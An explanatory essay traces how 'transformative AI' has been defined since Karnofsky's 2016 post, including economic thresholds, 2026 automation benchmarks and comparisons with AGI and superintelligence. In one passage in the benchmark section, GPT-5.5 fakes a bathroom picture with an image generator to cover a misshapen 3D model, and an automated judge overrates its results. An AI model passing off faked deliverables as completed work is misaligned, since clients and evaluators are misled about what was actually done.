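# Transformative artificial intelligence: its definitions, its thresholds and its role in arguments about existential risk

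## Where the term came from and what it was meant to do

Transformative AI means artificial intelligence that causes a change comparable to or greater than the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term classifies AI by the size of its consequences, not by how closely it resembles a human mind. People use the term when they ask how far AI could change the economy or whether AI could lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

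Holden Karnofsky brought the term into use in May 2016 in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), a blog post for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation that was planning to make risks from advanced AI a major priority that year. The post presented "transformative AI" as the organisation's own name for the kind of AI it had in mind. In November 2025, the organisation announced that it had changed its name to Coefficient Giving (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

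### A grant-maker's problem

A funder that gives to many unrelated causes needs a way to compare them. One of Open Philanthropy's main criteria was importance, meaning how many people a cause affects and how deeply. It also practised what Karnofsky calls hits-based giving, based on the view that one rare, enormous success can make up for many grants that achieve nothing. A funder with that outlook wants to know the most extreme outcome a cause could have, even if it is unlikely. In US policy, Open Philanthropy had considered changes worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

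Karnofsky thought some causes should be measured in a bigger unit. He proposed starting with the most significant developments in history and asking whether anything in the cause at hand could compare. He expected the answer to be no for most causes, but he saw a serious possibility that it was yes for AI.

Karnofsky thought AI might bring about a change comparable to the agricultural and industrial revolutions. New technologies and ideas, which people produced by applying their intelligence, seem to have driven both, so a machine that supplied more of that intelligence could drive another such change. He described two ways this could happen. AI could become broad enough to outperform people in a wide array of jobs, or it could contribute so much to science and engineering that some other world-changing technology arrived early.

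Karnofsky pointed out that changes this drastic have happened twice in roughly 10,000 years, including once in the last 300. Another would therefore not be unprecedented, though two cases are a poor basis for estimating its probability.

He asked the same question about other developments that competed with AI for attention: a much deeper command of human biology, very cheap clean energy, radically better manufacturing, pandemics, worst-case climate change, and upheavals in geopolitics or culture. He judged that most of these were not much more likely than transformative AI over the next 20 years (pandemics were the main exception), and that unexpectedly strong progress in AI could speed up almost any of them. He gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance in that period, and said that this estimate affected how high a priority AI became. The concept was meant to let a funder compare AI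 with pandemics or clean energy by measuring them all against the same historical events.

### What the definition leaves out

Karnofsky roughly defined transformative AI as any AI system that sets off "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". He added a more detailed definition based largely on the work that AI systems could do without human help. He deliberately left consciousness and emotion out of both versions because he wanted to classify AI by its impact on the world, and he thought debates about machine consciousness were irrelevant to that.

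Most of the terms in use in 2016 described what an AI system could do. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a survey of experts, describes narrow AI as built for a unique task or class of tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do roughly the full range of cognitive tasks that humans can. Surveys of AI researchers often ask about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that match or beat human workers, though the exact bar differs between surveys. Superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. *Transformative AI*, an AI Alignment Forum entry by plex, Yaakov T and Worley, points out that the term "transformative AI" refers to a system's effects on humanity, rather than to its capabilities as "AGI" and "superintelligence" do.

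Karnofsky meant the term to be broader than the more ambitious labels. He expected that anything deserving one of those labels would probably be transformative too, but he did not think the reverse held. An AI system that could read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments to test them would be transformative if it sped up technological progress as much as the Industrial Revolution did, even if it were useless at most other things people do. He was less sure about AI that removed most of the labour of interpreting surveillance data, which might or might not count depending on its effects.

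Cases like these mattered to him because their benefits and dangers could differ from those of a superintelligence and still deserve a funder's attention. They also affected his forecast. If transformation can come by many routes, some of which don't require reproducing most of what a human brain does, it may come sooner than full AGI. The drawback of this broader definition is that nobody can establish that a system is transformative just by testing it, because they also have to look at the world around it.

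### How large the yardstick is

Whether AI is transformative depends on how large a change counts as "comparable" to the two revolutions. The definition therefore requires a firmer idea of their size than most people's vague sense that they were important.

*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) summarises what historians have found about the agricultural and industrial revolutions. In the agricultural revolution, hunter-gatherers came to live in large, settled civilisations. The Industrial Revolution took place in Britain between the mid-18th and mid-19th centuries and brought mechanised manufacturing and factories, along with unprecedented population growth and a rising quality of life. Earlier periods of prosperity had faded, but growth after the Industrial Revolution sustained itself. The paper quotes the economic historian Joel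 Mokyr, who calls it "a phase transition in economic history".

In 2017 Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, tried to put numbers on it as a personal project. Muehlhauser, in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, looked for measures of human well-being and empowerment that scholars have estimated as far back as about 1000 BCE. He settled on six:

- life expectancy at birth
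- economic output per person
- the share of people in extreme poverty
- the energy each person captures per day, as food, fuel and raw materials
- war-making capacity
- the share of people living in a democracy

Muehlhauser included war-making capacity in his list of good things as a stand-in for technological power in general, reasoning that a society able to fly bombs across the world in hours can move people and goods just as fast. Military records are also unusually good.

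All six curves are nearly flat for most of recorded history and then rise sharply shortly after 1800. Average life expectancy probably stayed between 25 and 30 years throughout the pre-industrial era. By 2000 it was about 36 years above its pre-industrial peak. World output per person, in 1990 dollars adjusted for the cost of living, stayed between about $90 and $200 from ancient times until 1800. It reached $300 by 1850, $679 by 1900 and $6,539 by 2000.

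Muehlhauser then marked other famous events on the same chart, and hardly any of them left a visible trace. By his estimate, the Black Death killed about 9.7% of the world's population between 1345 and 1353, the largest share of any catastrophe on his list. Life expectancy must have plunged, but it recovered to roughly its old level. The Second World War killed about 2.9% of the people then alive, more in absolute numbers than any other event, yet it appears only as a small kink in the rising curve of world population. The First World War and the influenza pandemic of 1918 together killed about 4.1%, and they didn't change the curve's direction lastingly either. The Scientific Revolution of the 17th century also didn't change the direction of the curves at the time.

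The same goes for what writers call the second and third industrial revolutions, the spread of steel and electricity in the late 19th century and of computers in the late 20th, though this comparison is less straightforward. On Muehlhauser's figures, output per person rose between three- and fourfold in the 19th century and almost tenfold in the 20th, when electricity, engines and then computers were spreading. Most of the gain therefore came after the classic period of steam and cotton. The first Industrial Revolution dwarfs its successors only if one credits it with the acceleration in growth and treats later gains as a continuation of the new trend. That reading is reasonable, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also use the name for the whole shift to modern growth. The standard for comparison is then a change in growth lasting two centuries, rather than a few decades of British factory-building.

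Muehlhauser acknowledges other weaknesses. He assumed for convenience that the Industrial Revolution caused the change, and said that this was quite plausibly wrong. He found no usable long-run data on happiness or the quality of social life, which many people would say matter most. His figures for energy and war-making cover only the leading regions of East and West. The chart omits the agricultural revolution because it mostly predates written records, so half of the benchmark rests on a qualitative judgement.

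The Industrial Revolution may also have been a less abrupt break than the flat-then-steep curves suggest. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* reports a very crude analysis that plots the size of the world economy against the time it took to double, with both on logarithmic scales. On that graph the Industrial Revolution falls almost exactly on the earlier trend. That would make the change less surprising but no smaller, and Karnofsky's definition is based on its size.

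A universal cure for cancer, one of Muehlhauser's examples, would fall far short of transformative in this sense. It would be among the greatest achievements in the history of medicine, but it would add only about 2.83 years to life expectancy in the United States, and less elsewhere.

The change could also be for the worse. Muehlhauser found no negative transition of comparable size in recorded history, so he had to guess what would cause one. He said he would begin to worry seriously about a "reverse industrial revolution" if a catastrophe killed 15% of the world's population within three decades, about 1.1 billion people at the time. He called the figure somewhat arbitrary and added that a global authoritarian regime might bend the curves downward while killing far fewer people.

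### Why readers took it to mean something smaller

In 2019, Muehlhauser explained the term again in a short note, *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*. He reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. He found this understandable, because talk of a coming "4th industrial revolution" was widespread and sounded like the same idea, though people who use that phrase usually mean a much smaller change. He reproduced his six curves to show the difference.

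The everyday use of "transform" probably added to the confusion. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone collected examples from 2018 alone in which the consultancy Deloitte, the Brookings Institution and the White House described AI as already transforming finance, the world or American life. Others compared AI to electricity, which is a weaker claim than saying it will be transformative in Karnofsky's sense. Electricity is a standard example of a general-purpose technology, as are steam engines, semiconductors and computers. Such technologies start with much room for improvement, spread across the economy, find many uses and have wide spillovers. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think that electricity and the internal combustion engine had large effects but did not by themselves remake civilisation as agriculture did, or raise human well-being as sharply as the Industrial Revolution did.

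Academic writers loosened the term too. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone compared Karnofsky's definition with three later ones. In 2018 the political scientist Allan Dafoe wrote of advanced AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", a phrase that includes no historical comparison. A year later, he and Baobao Zhang restored the comparison with the Industrial Revolution. Michael Horowitz, also in 2018, used the term for AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence. This defines the term by ability, which Karnofsky had tried to avoid, and any chatbot that can both write code and summarise a contract would seem to qualify. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found all four definitions ambiguous, including Karnofsky's, since he never specified what makes a change comparable to the Industrial Revolution.

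### Who uses the term now

The most prominent user of the term is probably Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith's January 2026 document on how the company wants those models to behave, gives Anthropic's mission as "to ensure that the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI". Several people connect the company to the 2016 post. The document credits Karnofsky and Chris Olah with significant contributions. Olah was one of the three technical advisers Karnofsky relied on most in 2016, and another was Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic.

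Anthropic uses a slightly different comparison. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that one reason for founding the company was the belief that AI's impact might be comparable to "the industrial and scientific revolutions". Those two events differ greatly in size on Muehlhauser's chart.

Economists have also taken up the term. *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2026), published by the University of Chicago Press, collects sixteen studies that grew out of a conference at Stanford in September 2025. Their subjects range from wages and market power to how much a society should spend on reducing existential risk from AI. The editors' *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”* says they told contributors to suspend disbelief, assume that the technology exists and work out what follows. They described that technology using Amodei's phrase "country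 of geniuses in a data center", meaning millions of systems that match or exceed the brightest people in virtually every cognitive field, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a human.

The editors' definition is much closer to superintelligence than to Karnofsky's inclusive category. It also leaves the transformation for the economists to derive, whereas Karnofsky made it part of the definition. In the volume's chapter on research and development, Benjamin Jones argues that physical experiments, regulatory approval and slow adoption would hold back innovation even if machine intelligence were unlimited. Under the editors' definition, he is describing transformative AI with a delayed effect, whereas under Karnofsky's the AI becomes transformative only if the effect eventually arrives.

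Some writers now barely distinguish transformative AI from related terms. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude's Constitutional Structure*, treats AGI, transformative AI and superintelligence as alternative names for powerful AI. Coefficient Giving still uses the term in its grant-making. Its Navigating Transformative AI Fund supports technical safety research and AI governance work to reduce the risk of global catastrophe, according to Research Connect's *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund*.

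Karnofsky conceded in 2016 that his rough definition left a great deal of room for judgement. Later writers have tried three ways of making the definition more precise. Some call AI transformative when it can do a large enough share of the work tasks that people now do. Others require an acceleration of world economic growth on the scale of the one that followed 1800. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone require irreversible change, which no motivated group could undo.

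## Human-level performance across many tasks

Karnofsky tried to reduce the room for judgement with the longer definition in his 2016 post, and he relied on it where his forecast needed more detail. Under this definition AI is transformative if it meets at least one of three conditions, which one can call the science, work and AI-technology conditions:

- Science: AI could do everything that human scientists need to do, without their help, to develop some other technology, and people eventually credit that technology as the main driver of a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.
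- Work: AI could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or the tasks that earned more than half of the world's wages. It must do them without help and at roughly the cost of employing people.
- AI technology: a technology that consists largely of AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver of a change on that scale.

### What each condition requires

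The science condition requires AI to be able to do the research alone, though it doesn't have to work alone in practice. Karnofsky thought scientists and AI together might make faster progress than AI by itself. He stressed unaided research to distinguish this kind of AI from the systems of 2016, which people used as tools.

Whether an AI system meets the condition also depends partly on historical events, which no test of the system can settle. Suppose a system could do every step of the research behind a cheap fusion reactor. It meets the condition if the reactor remakes the world economy, but not if cheap solar panels arrive first and hardly anyone builds the reactor, even though its abilities are the same in both cases.

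The work condition is only about ability and price, so it is the easiest to test. Karnofsky thought that AI this broad would probably be enough for a major economic transformation. He also expected it to far surpass people in some fields and so meet one of the other conditions.

The AI-technology condition requires no particular level of ability. A system that could only interpret camera footage would qualify if it changed the way states govern as deeply as factories changed the way people work. Under this condition AI is itself the invention, whereas under the science condition it helps to invent something else.

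Karnofsky thought that AI that met the detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one too, but he said that neither strictly implies the other. For example, AI might meet the detailed definition's work condition, because it could do most of the jobs of 2016 at an affordable price, but cause no transition because governments forbid its use.

Conversely, AI could meet the rough definition, by setting off a transition on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, without meeting the science, work or AI-technology conditions. This would happen if AI tripled the pace of research in a hundred fields but always needed human colleagues, and if the resulting upheaval came from so many inventions that nobody could name a main one. The AI would fail the science and work conditions because it needed human help, and the AI-technology condition because no single AI technology drove the change.

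### Automating research

In his 2021 blog post *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky used "transformative AI" more loosely, for AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future". He focused on one kind of AI that he thought could do this, which he called PASTA, for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement. PASTA is AI that can essentially automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. Unlike the science condition, this definition doesn't depend on which inventions later generations credit.

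PASTA could be one system or many, but Karnofsky expected it to emerge from many, without anyone planning the whole. Companies might train some systems to write papers, others to criticise blueprints or look for errors, and "manager" systems to divide up the work, until together they did everything that used to require a person. PASTA could be narrower than AGI, since research doesn't require every ability people have. Karnofsky wanted to avoid the arguments about AGI, and he thought something narrower would matter just as much.

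Karnofsky singled out research because he thought that the number of human minds limits innovation. People's ideas make the world richer, but the human population grows slowly. Computers already help, but they can't yet do everything needed to come up with new ideas and build more computers. PASTA systems could copy themselves, run at higher speeds and look for cheaper ways to make more PASTA systems, which would then have more ideas.

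One reader of the series objected that the definition leaves open how large the speed-up has to be, since AI could automate research yet make it only slightly faster. A scientist from the past might well conclude that we have already automated most of science, because computers now do the calculations, simulations and illustrations that people once did by hand. Going from 90% to 99% automation could also take years, with growth continuing at ordinary rates. Karnofsky replied that some degree of automation would make science dramatically faster than it has ever been. He conceded that this was not self-evident and that his series had not tightly proven it, but in support he pointed to the feedback loop between ideas and AI systems, projections of what would happen if population stopped limiting innovation, and the enormous potential of particular technologies.

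The objection is right about the definition. Karnofsky replies by predicting what PASTA would do, but he doesn't add a minimum speed-up to the definition.

The prediction has simple arithmetic behind it, though, which assumes that the number of scientists stays fixed, AI does its share of the work instantly, and nothing else causes delay. If AI does 90% of the work on each project, the scientists can finish up to ten times as many projects. At 99% they can finish up to a hundred times as many, and at 100% their number no longer limits output. Automating the last few percent would then increase output more than all the earlier automation.

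But something else usually does cause delay, such as an experiment that takes months. Jones, in a chapter on such bottlenecks in the volume edited by Agrawal and colleagues, also concludes that covering a broad range of tasks matters more than superintelligence in a narrow range. The arithmetic also depends on a fixed list of tasks. When machines took over scientists' calculations, the scientists moved on to work the machines couldn't do, so the human share of research never shrank to the few percent that a list of tasks from 1900 would suggest.

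### From half of all jobs to every task

In a July 2025 podcast interview, Anthropic co-founder Benjamin Mann described a test close to Karnofsky's work condition (Lenny's Newsletter, *Anthropic co-founder on quitting OpenAI, AGI predictions, $100M talent wars, 20% unemployment*). He called it the economic Turing test and said he hadn't invented it. According to the transcript, *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann* (2025), an employer takes on an agent for one to three months in a particular job. The agent passes the test for that job if the employer decides to hire it and it turns out to be a machine.

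Mann suggested extending the test from one job to the whole economy by using a basket of jobs, like the basket of goods statisticians use to measure inflation. He would call AI transformative once it passes the test for about half of the jobs in the basket, weighted by money, though he added that the exact threshold didn't matter much.

A trial of several months tests things that a list of tasks easily misses, such as whether a worker is reliable and notices when instructions make no sense. But the employer isn't supposed to know who is doing the work, which is hard to arrange for physical jobs such as bricklaying. Taken literally, the test suits only jobs that can be done remotely. If those jobs account for less than half of all wages, no AI could reach Mann's threshold.

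Mann said he preferred "transformative AI" to "AGI" because the term concerns whether AI is transforming society and the economy. His test measures whether employers would want to hire the AI, which is slightly different. He expected massive effects to follow, but slowly, because institutions resist change.

Other definitions are stricter. The "country of geniuses in a data center" that Agrawal and colleagues described to their contributors includes the number of copies and their speed, which the work condition does not. A million copies that each work ten times as fast as a person can do the work of ten million people. The description doesn't mention physical work.

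The economists Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) give the strictest version of this definition in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. They define transformative AI as AI that would let unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than humans. Such AI could automate all human labour if society put it to use. The paper then gives Karnofsky's rough definition as if the two were equivalent, but his condition about work requires only about half as much.

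Growiec and colleagues also express the threshold mathematically. They let H stand for human cognitive work and AI for the work of AI systems, and combine the two into a total cognitive input S:

S = (βH^ω + (1 − β)AI^ω)^(1/ω)

Here β sets the relative weight of human work, and ω (omega) sets how easily AI can replace it. In the following examples, β is one half and H stays at 1 unless stated otherwise. If ω is −1, the work requires both people and AI. Raising AI from 1 to 100 then raises S only from 1 to 1.98, and no amount of AI can raise it above 2. If ω is 1, AI can replace people completely, and the same increase raises S from 1 to 50.5. Without any human work, S is zero in the first case and still 50 in the second. In this model, AI becomes transformative when ω is above zero for every essential task. Before that, there is a transition period in which people remain necessary for some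 essential tasks and AI can fully automate the rest.

"Every task" includes physical work such as plumbing and nursing. The three economists note in a footnote that manual work may take longer to automate than cognitive work, and that a shortage of robots could temporarily favour manual workers. Under a literal reading of their definition, AI that could do all of the world's office work but not plumbing would not be transformative.

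### One small economy, four thresholds

An invented economy makes the differences easier to see. It has 100 full-time jobs. People can do 30 of them remotely, and these earn 55% of all wages. The other 70 require someone to be on site and earn 45%, so the average remote job pays almost three times as much as the average on-site job. Consider three AI systems, each of which works without help and costs about as much as a person:

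- The first can do all 30 remote jobs and nothing else.
- The second runs robots that can do 60 of the on-site jobs. If all on-site jobs pay the same, these earn about 39% of wages.
- The third can do 60% of the tasks in every job but can't do any job completely.

| Threshold | 30 remote jobs | 60 on-site jobs | 60% of the tasks in every job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most full-time jobs | Fails | Passes | Depends on the reading |
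| Over half of wages | Passes | Fails | Depends on the reading |
| Economic Turing test, half of jobs by money | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Every valuable task | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Karnofsky's work condition joins the first two thresholds with "and/or", so passing either is enough. The remote-work system meets his condition even though it can't do the jobs of 70 of the 100 workers. The robots meet it too, although the two systems have no job in common. In the real world, counting wages also gives much more weight to rich countries, where the same work pays far more, while counting jobs gives a farm worker in Malawi as much weight as a lawyer in New York.

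The third system is harder to judge because Karnofsky wrote of tasks that "account for" jobs and wages. If one divides each job's wage equally among its tasks, the system does 60% of the work, measured by either jobs or wages, and passes. If one counts only the jobs it can do from beginning to end, it scores zero.

Neither reading is very satisfying. A score of zero misses a big change, because if people have to do only 40% of each job, 40 workers could in principle do what used to take 100. Dividing up the wage is also a problem, because employers pay for jobs and not for separate tasks. A hospital may pay a surgeon mostly for the hour in the operating theatre, even if the surgeon also spends many hours on paperwork.

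The base year also matters. Suppose companies adopt the remote-work system and total pay in those 30 jobs falls from 55 to 10 units, while the other 70 jobs still pay 45. The remote jobs now account for only 18% of wages. Measured against current wages, the AI would fall below the threshold because its own adoption had lowered pay for the work it does. Fixing the year prevents this, and it also prevents people from repeatedly redefining "real work" as whatever machines don't do yet.

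The drawback of a fixed list is that it contains no new jobs. People who lost arithmetic jobs to calculators could learn other work that no calculator could do. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, use this example to argue that AI is different, because AI able to do all of today's remote work would probably have the general skills to learn tomorrow's. That may well be right, but Karnofsky's condition doesn't require the ability to learn new work. A large collection of specialised machines that covered most of the tasks of 2016 would also meet it, even if they could learn nothing new.

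### How the AI of 2026 measures up

The index Mazeika and colleagues introduced in that paper is among the most direct evidence on the work condition. It contains 240 freelance projects, most of them samples of past work sold by professionals on the platform Upwork. The projects include architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. They took the professionals a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200, while the averages were 28.9 hours and $633.

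An AI agent receives the written brief and the necessary files, then works alone. Three human evaluators compare the result with the professional's version and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues reported that the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. The projects it completed were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. The agents' failures included corrupted files and an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes.

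By July 2026 the best score was 15.8%, from Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model's product page, lists scores between 17.9% and 21.3% for three other recent models.

Some of that rise comes from better testing. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the agents originally had only one hour per project and little suitable software. In the July tests they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticised the first one's work. But better testing is probably not the main reason. Claude Opus 4.5 had already received more time and software but scored only about 4%. Fable 5.2 also scored more than twice as high as Fable 5.1, its immediate predecessor.

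The cost requirement looks achievable for this kind of work. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, less than the median price of a professional. But a client would also have to pay for failed attempts. If every attempt had used the whole budget, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, compared with an average human price of $633. Many attempts cost less than the maximum, and a higher success rate would reduce the cost of each acceptable result.

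"Unaided" is more of a problem, because someone has to check which results are good. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, which estimated GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9%, while human evaluators put it at 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and the 3D model was a misshapen mass. A judge could catch this only by opening the 3D file.

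A score of 41.3% also doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3% of the world's work, or even of its remote work, because Mazeika and colleagues left out physical labour, projects that involve talking to the client, and jobs that require a team. In the invented economy, AI that did 41.3% of remote work by value would cover about 23% of all wages. It would need to do 91% of remote work to cover half.

The choice of projects matters at least as much as the choice of threshold. In February 2026, the top score was 4% on the Remote Labor Index and 74% on another test, OpenAI's GDPval, so estimates of how much paid digital work AI could do depended heavily on the test used. The Remote Labor Index leans towards design, video and sound, while GDPval covers 44 occupations and consists mostly of research and writing tasks, which take a professional about seven hours on average. GDPval's score counts the cases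 in which AI matches or beats a human expert.

Brand and Burnham doubt that even a perfect score on such tests would mean AI could take over whole professions, because the tasks are well defined and come with the information needed to complete them. They expect AI that scores highly to change jobs as it has changed programming, with people spending more of their time planning, delegating and checking. That would resemble the third system in the invented economy.

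Epoch AI, the research organisation that published their review, has tried to get closer to real employment by giving AI the regular work of its own staff, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against the standards they apply to people. In a follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two in the title, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. These studies are about as close as anyone has come to Mann's test, but they cover one small organisation, and the staff who judged the work knew they were evaluating AI.

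None of these tests covers physical work. Anthropic's table includes a robotics score, which rose from 27.6% for Fable 5.1 to 64.9% for Fable 5.2, but the robots are simulated. AI could meet the wage version of the work condition without doing physical work if remote jobs accounted for more than half of the world's wages, but the definition that Growiec and colleagues use requires physical work.

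The strongest evidence for the science condition and PASTA comes from mathematics. In 2026 AI proved results that mathematicians had been trying to prove for decades. A proof is a finished piece of research, and mathematics needs no laboratory, so AI can do the work from the statement of a problem to its solution. However, these problems had already been posed, so solving them doesn't show that AI can decide which questions are worth asking. Most technologies that could transform the world would also need experiments, prototypes and factories.

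AI also does a growing part of the research that produces new AI, which is where Karnofsky's feedback loop would begin. The newsletter Import AI (2026) treats success at writing GPU kernels, the small programs that run calculations on AI chips, as a meaningful sign of how well AI systems can build themselves. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as well suited to repeatedly measuring a machine-learning system, changing it and checking whether it improved.

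A high AI share of such work doesn't necessarily mean that AI has replaced people. In *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann*, Mann put the share of code written by Claude at about 95%, and added that another way to describe this was that people now produced 10 or 20 times as much code. If engineers write as much code as before and AI writes another 19 times that amount, total output is 20 times as large and AI's share is 95%, but no engineers have been replaced. PASTA requires that the research could continue without the engineers, and AI's share of the code can't show whether it could.

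The AI-technology condition depends on how much surveillance or autonomous weapons change the world. A test can show that AI recognises faces or steers a drone well, but it can't measure that change.

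## How transformative AI differs from narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

The common names for advanced AI describe different things about it. "Narrow" and "general" describe how many kinds of task a system can do, "superintelligent" describes how far it outperforms people, and "transformative" describes its consequences for the world.

Range and height can vary separately. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, a paper from Google DeepMind, sort AI systems into narrow and general ones and then give each a level of performance:

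- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better
- Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult
- Expert: at least as good as the top 10% of skilled adults
- Exceptional: at least as good as the top 1%
- Superhuman: better than everyone

"Skilled" means that a system that writes English is compared only with people fluent in English. A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may do much better on some.

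AlphaGo beat the world's best Go players, but it could only play Go. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, cite it as an example of "Virtuoso Narrow AI", where Virtuoso is the earlier name for the Exceptional level. ChatGPT in 2023 could handle a wide range of tasks at a modest level of skill, and Morris and colleagues classed it as Emerging AGI.

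Superintelligence normally requires both generality and superhuman performance. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reserves the term for systems that outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks, which excludes systems that are superhuman in only a few domains.

Neither the range of a system's abilities nor their level measures its effects on the world. Morris and colleagues think a system that has been shown to do the tasks should count as AGI even if nobody uses it, because legal, ethical and social obstacles can keep a capable system out of use. A company could therefore have an AGI that it never used outside its laboratory and that had no transformative effect.

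### Four hard cases

AlphaFold, another Google DeepMind system, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. It is narrow, since it can't write a letter or play chess. Finding one protein's shape in a laboratory can take months or years, while AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. Two of its developers won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

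AlphaFold is superhuman at predicting protein structures and very valuable to science, but it hasn't changed the course of civilisation. Muehlhauser estimates that even a universal cure for cancer would have far less impact than the Industrial Revolution. AlphaFold could still prove transformative if it led to a much larger change in medicine or manufacturing. People would then have to decide how much of the change to credit to AlphaFold and how much to the laboratories and factories that built on it.

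Mass surveillance could transform the world with AI that is just as narrow. A million cameras record 24 million hours of footage a day, and a police force would need three million people on eight-hour shifts to watch it all. Software that only recognises faces and notes who meets whom would remove that limit. If a small group used it to control most of the world for generations, the software would be transformative, though nobody would call it AGI or superintelligence. If it only helped the police to find stolen cars, it would be neither transformative nor general. (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone have a separate term, "narrowly transformative AI", for lasting change within one area of life.)

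An AI system can also be general without being transformative, if it is too expensive or too restricted to change much. Suppose an AI could do any office job as well as a skilled professional but cost $5,000 an hour. It would count as Competent AGI, but employers would use it only for the few tasks worth that much.

Price and restricted access have not limited the use of the leading models of 2026 for long. Willison (2026) noted in *GPT‑6 Astra* that OpenAI released the model to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and planned to open it to all paying ChatGPT users within days. A million tokens of output, roughly 750,000 English words, cost $50.

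A system can also have effects when access to it is restricted. OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The company said that an internal model more capable than Astra generated the proof, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). If the proof holds up, other mathematicians can build on it without using the model.

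The engineer Eric Drexler described a collection of narrow systems, which he called comprehensive AI services, that could together replace most human labour. One service might translate documents, another design circuits and a third plan deliveries. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could produce a service for any customer need that existing ones didn't meet. Drexler regarded agents that pursue their own goals as just one kind of product in such a collection, and he didn't think progress depended on them.

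Each of these services could be narrow, in which case the collection would be AGI only if it counted as a single system. Drexler thought the collection could reach a superintelligent level, so the same question arises for the term "superintelligence". It doesn't arise for "transformative", which describes AI by its effects. If the services replaced most human labour and remade the economy, they would be transformative whether they counted as one system or many.

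A wide range of abilities can still help make AI transformative. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, argues that AI with a narrower range than people remains a tool that makes them more productive, whereas AI that could do almost everything a person can would be more like an addition to the workforce. This is a good reason to expect AGI to be transformative, but not to treat the two terms as synonyms. Todd, like Karnofsky, allows for transformative AI that is good at little besides research.

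### Definitions a regulator can use

The right definition also depends on who needs it. Matthijs Maas, in LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, collected 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI and sorted them into four families. (LawAI is the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation.)

| Family | What the definition describes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Form | What kind of system it is | AGI, superintelligence, comprehensive AI services |
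| Development path | How people build it | AI that simulates a human brain, models above a certain amount of computing power |
| Societal impact | How it changes society | Transformative AI, general-purpose technology |
| Critical capability | Particular things it can do that matter greatly | AI that can replicate itself or automate research |

Karnofsky's PASTA belongs in the capability family because it describes what AI can do, although he presented it as a kind of transformative AI.

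Maas thinks definitions based on AI's form or development path suit engineers, while those based on its impact suit people who study how AI changes society. He finds definitions based on critical capabilities the most promising for regulation, though he warns that many of the terms need more work.

Maas takes his main criteria for a legal definition from the researcher Jonas Schuett. The definition should cover neither too much nor too little, and it should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. Maas adds the criterion of "ex ante clarity", meaning that people can tell in advance whether the definition covers a model, ideally before the model is released or even developed.

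"Transformative AI" does badly on this criterion. A company planning a model can't know whether it will change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and a regulator who waited to find out would be too late to prevent any harm. The word is also risky in a statute because, as Maas points out, courts in many jurisdictions give legal terms their ordinary meaning. A judge might well understand "transformative" as most of the people Muehlhauser spoke to did, and apply the law to any AI that disrupts an industry.

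A company does know how much computing power it plans to use. Engineers estimate the number of calculations in a training run by multiplying the number of adjustable values in the model by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six. A model with 300 billion adjustable values trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 1.8 × 10^25 calculations, or 9 × 10^24 with half as much data.

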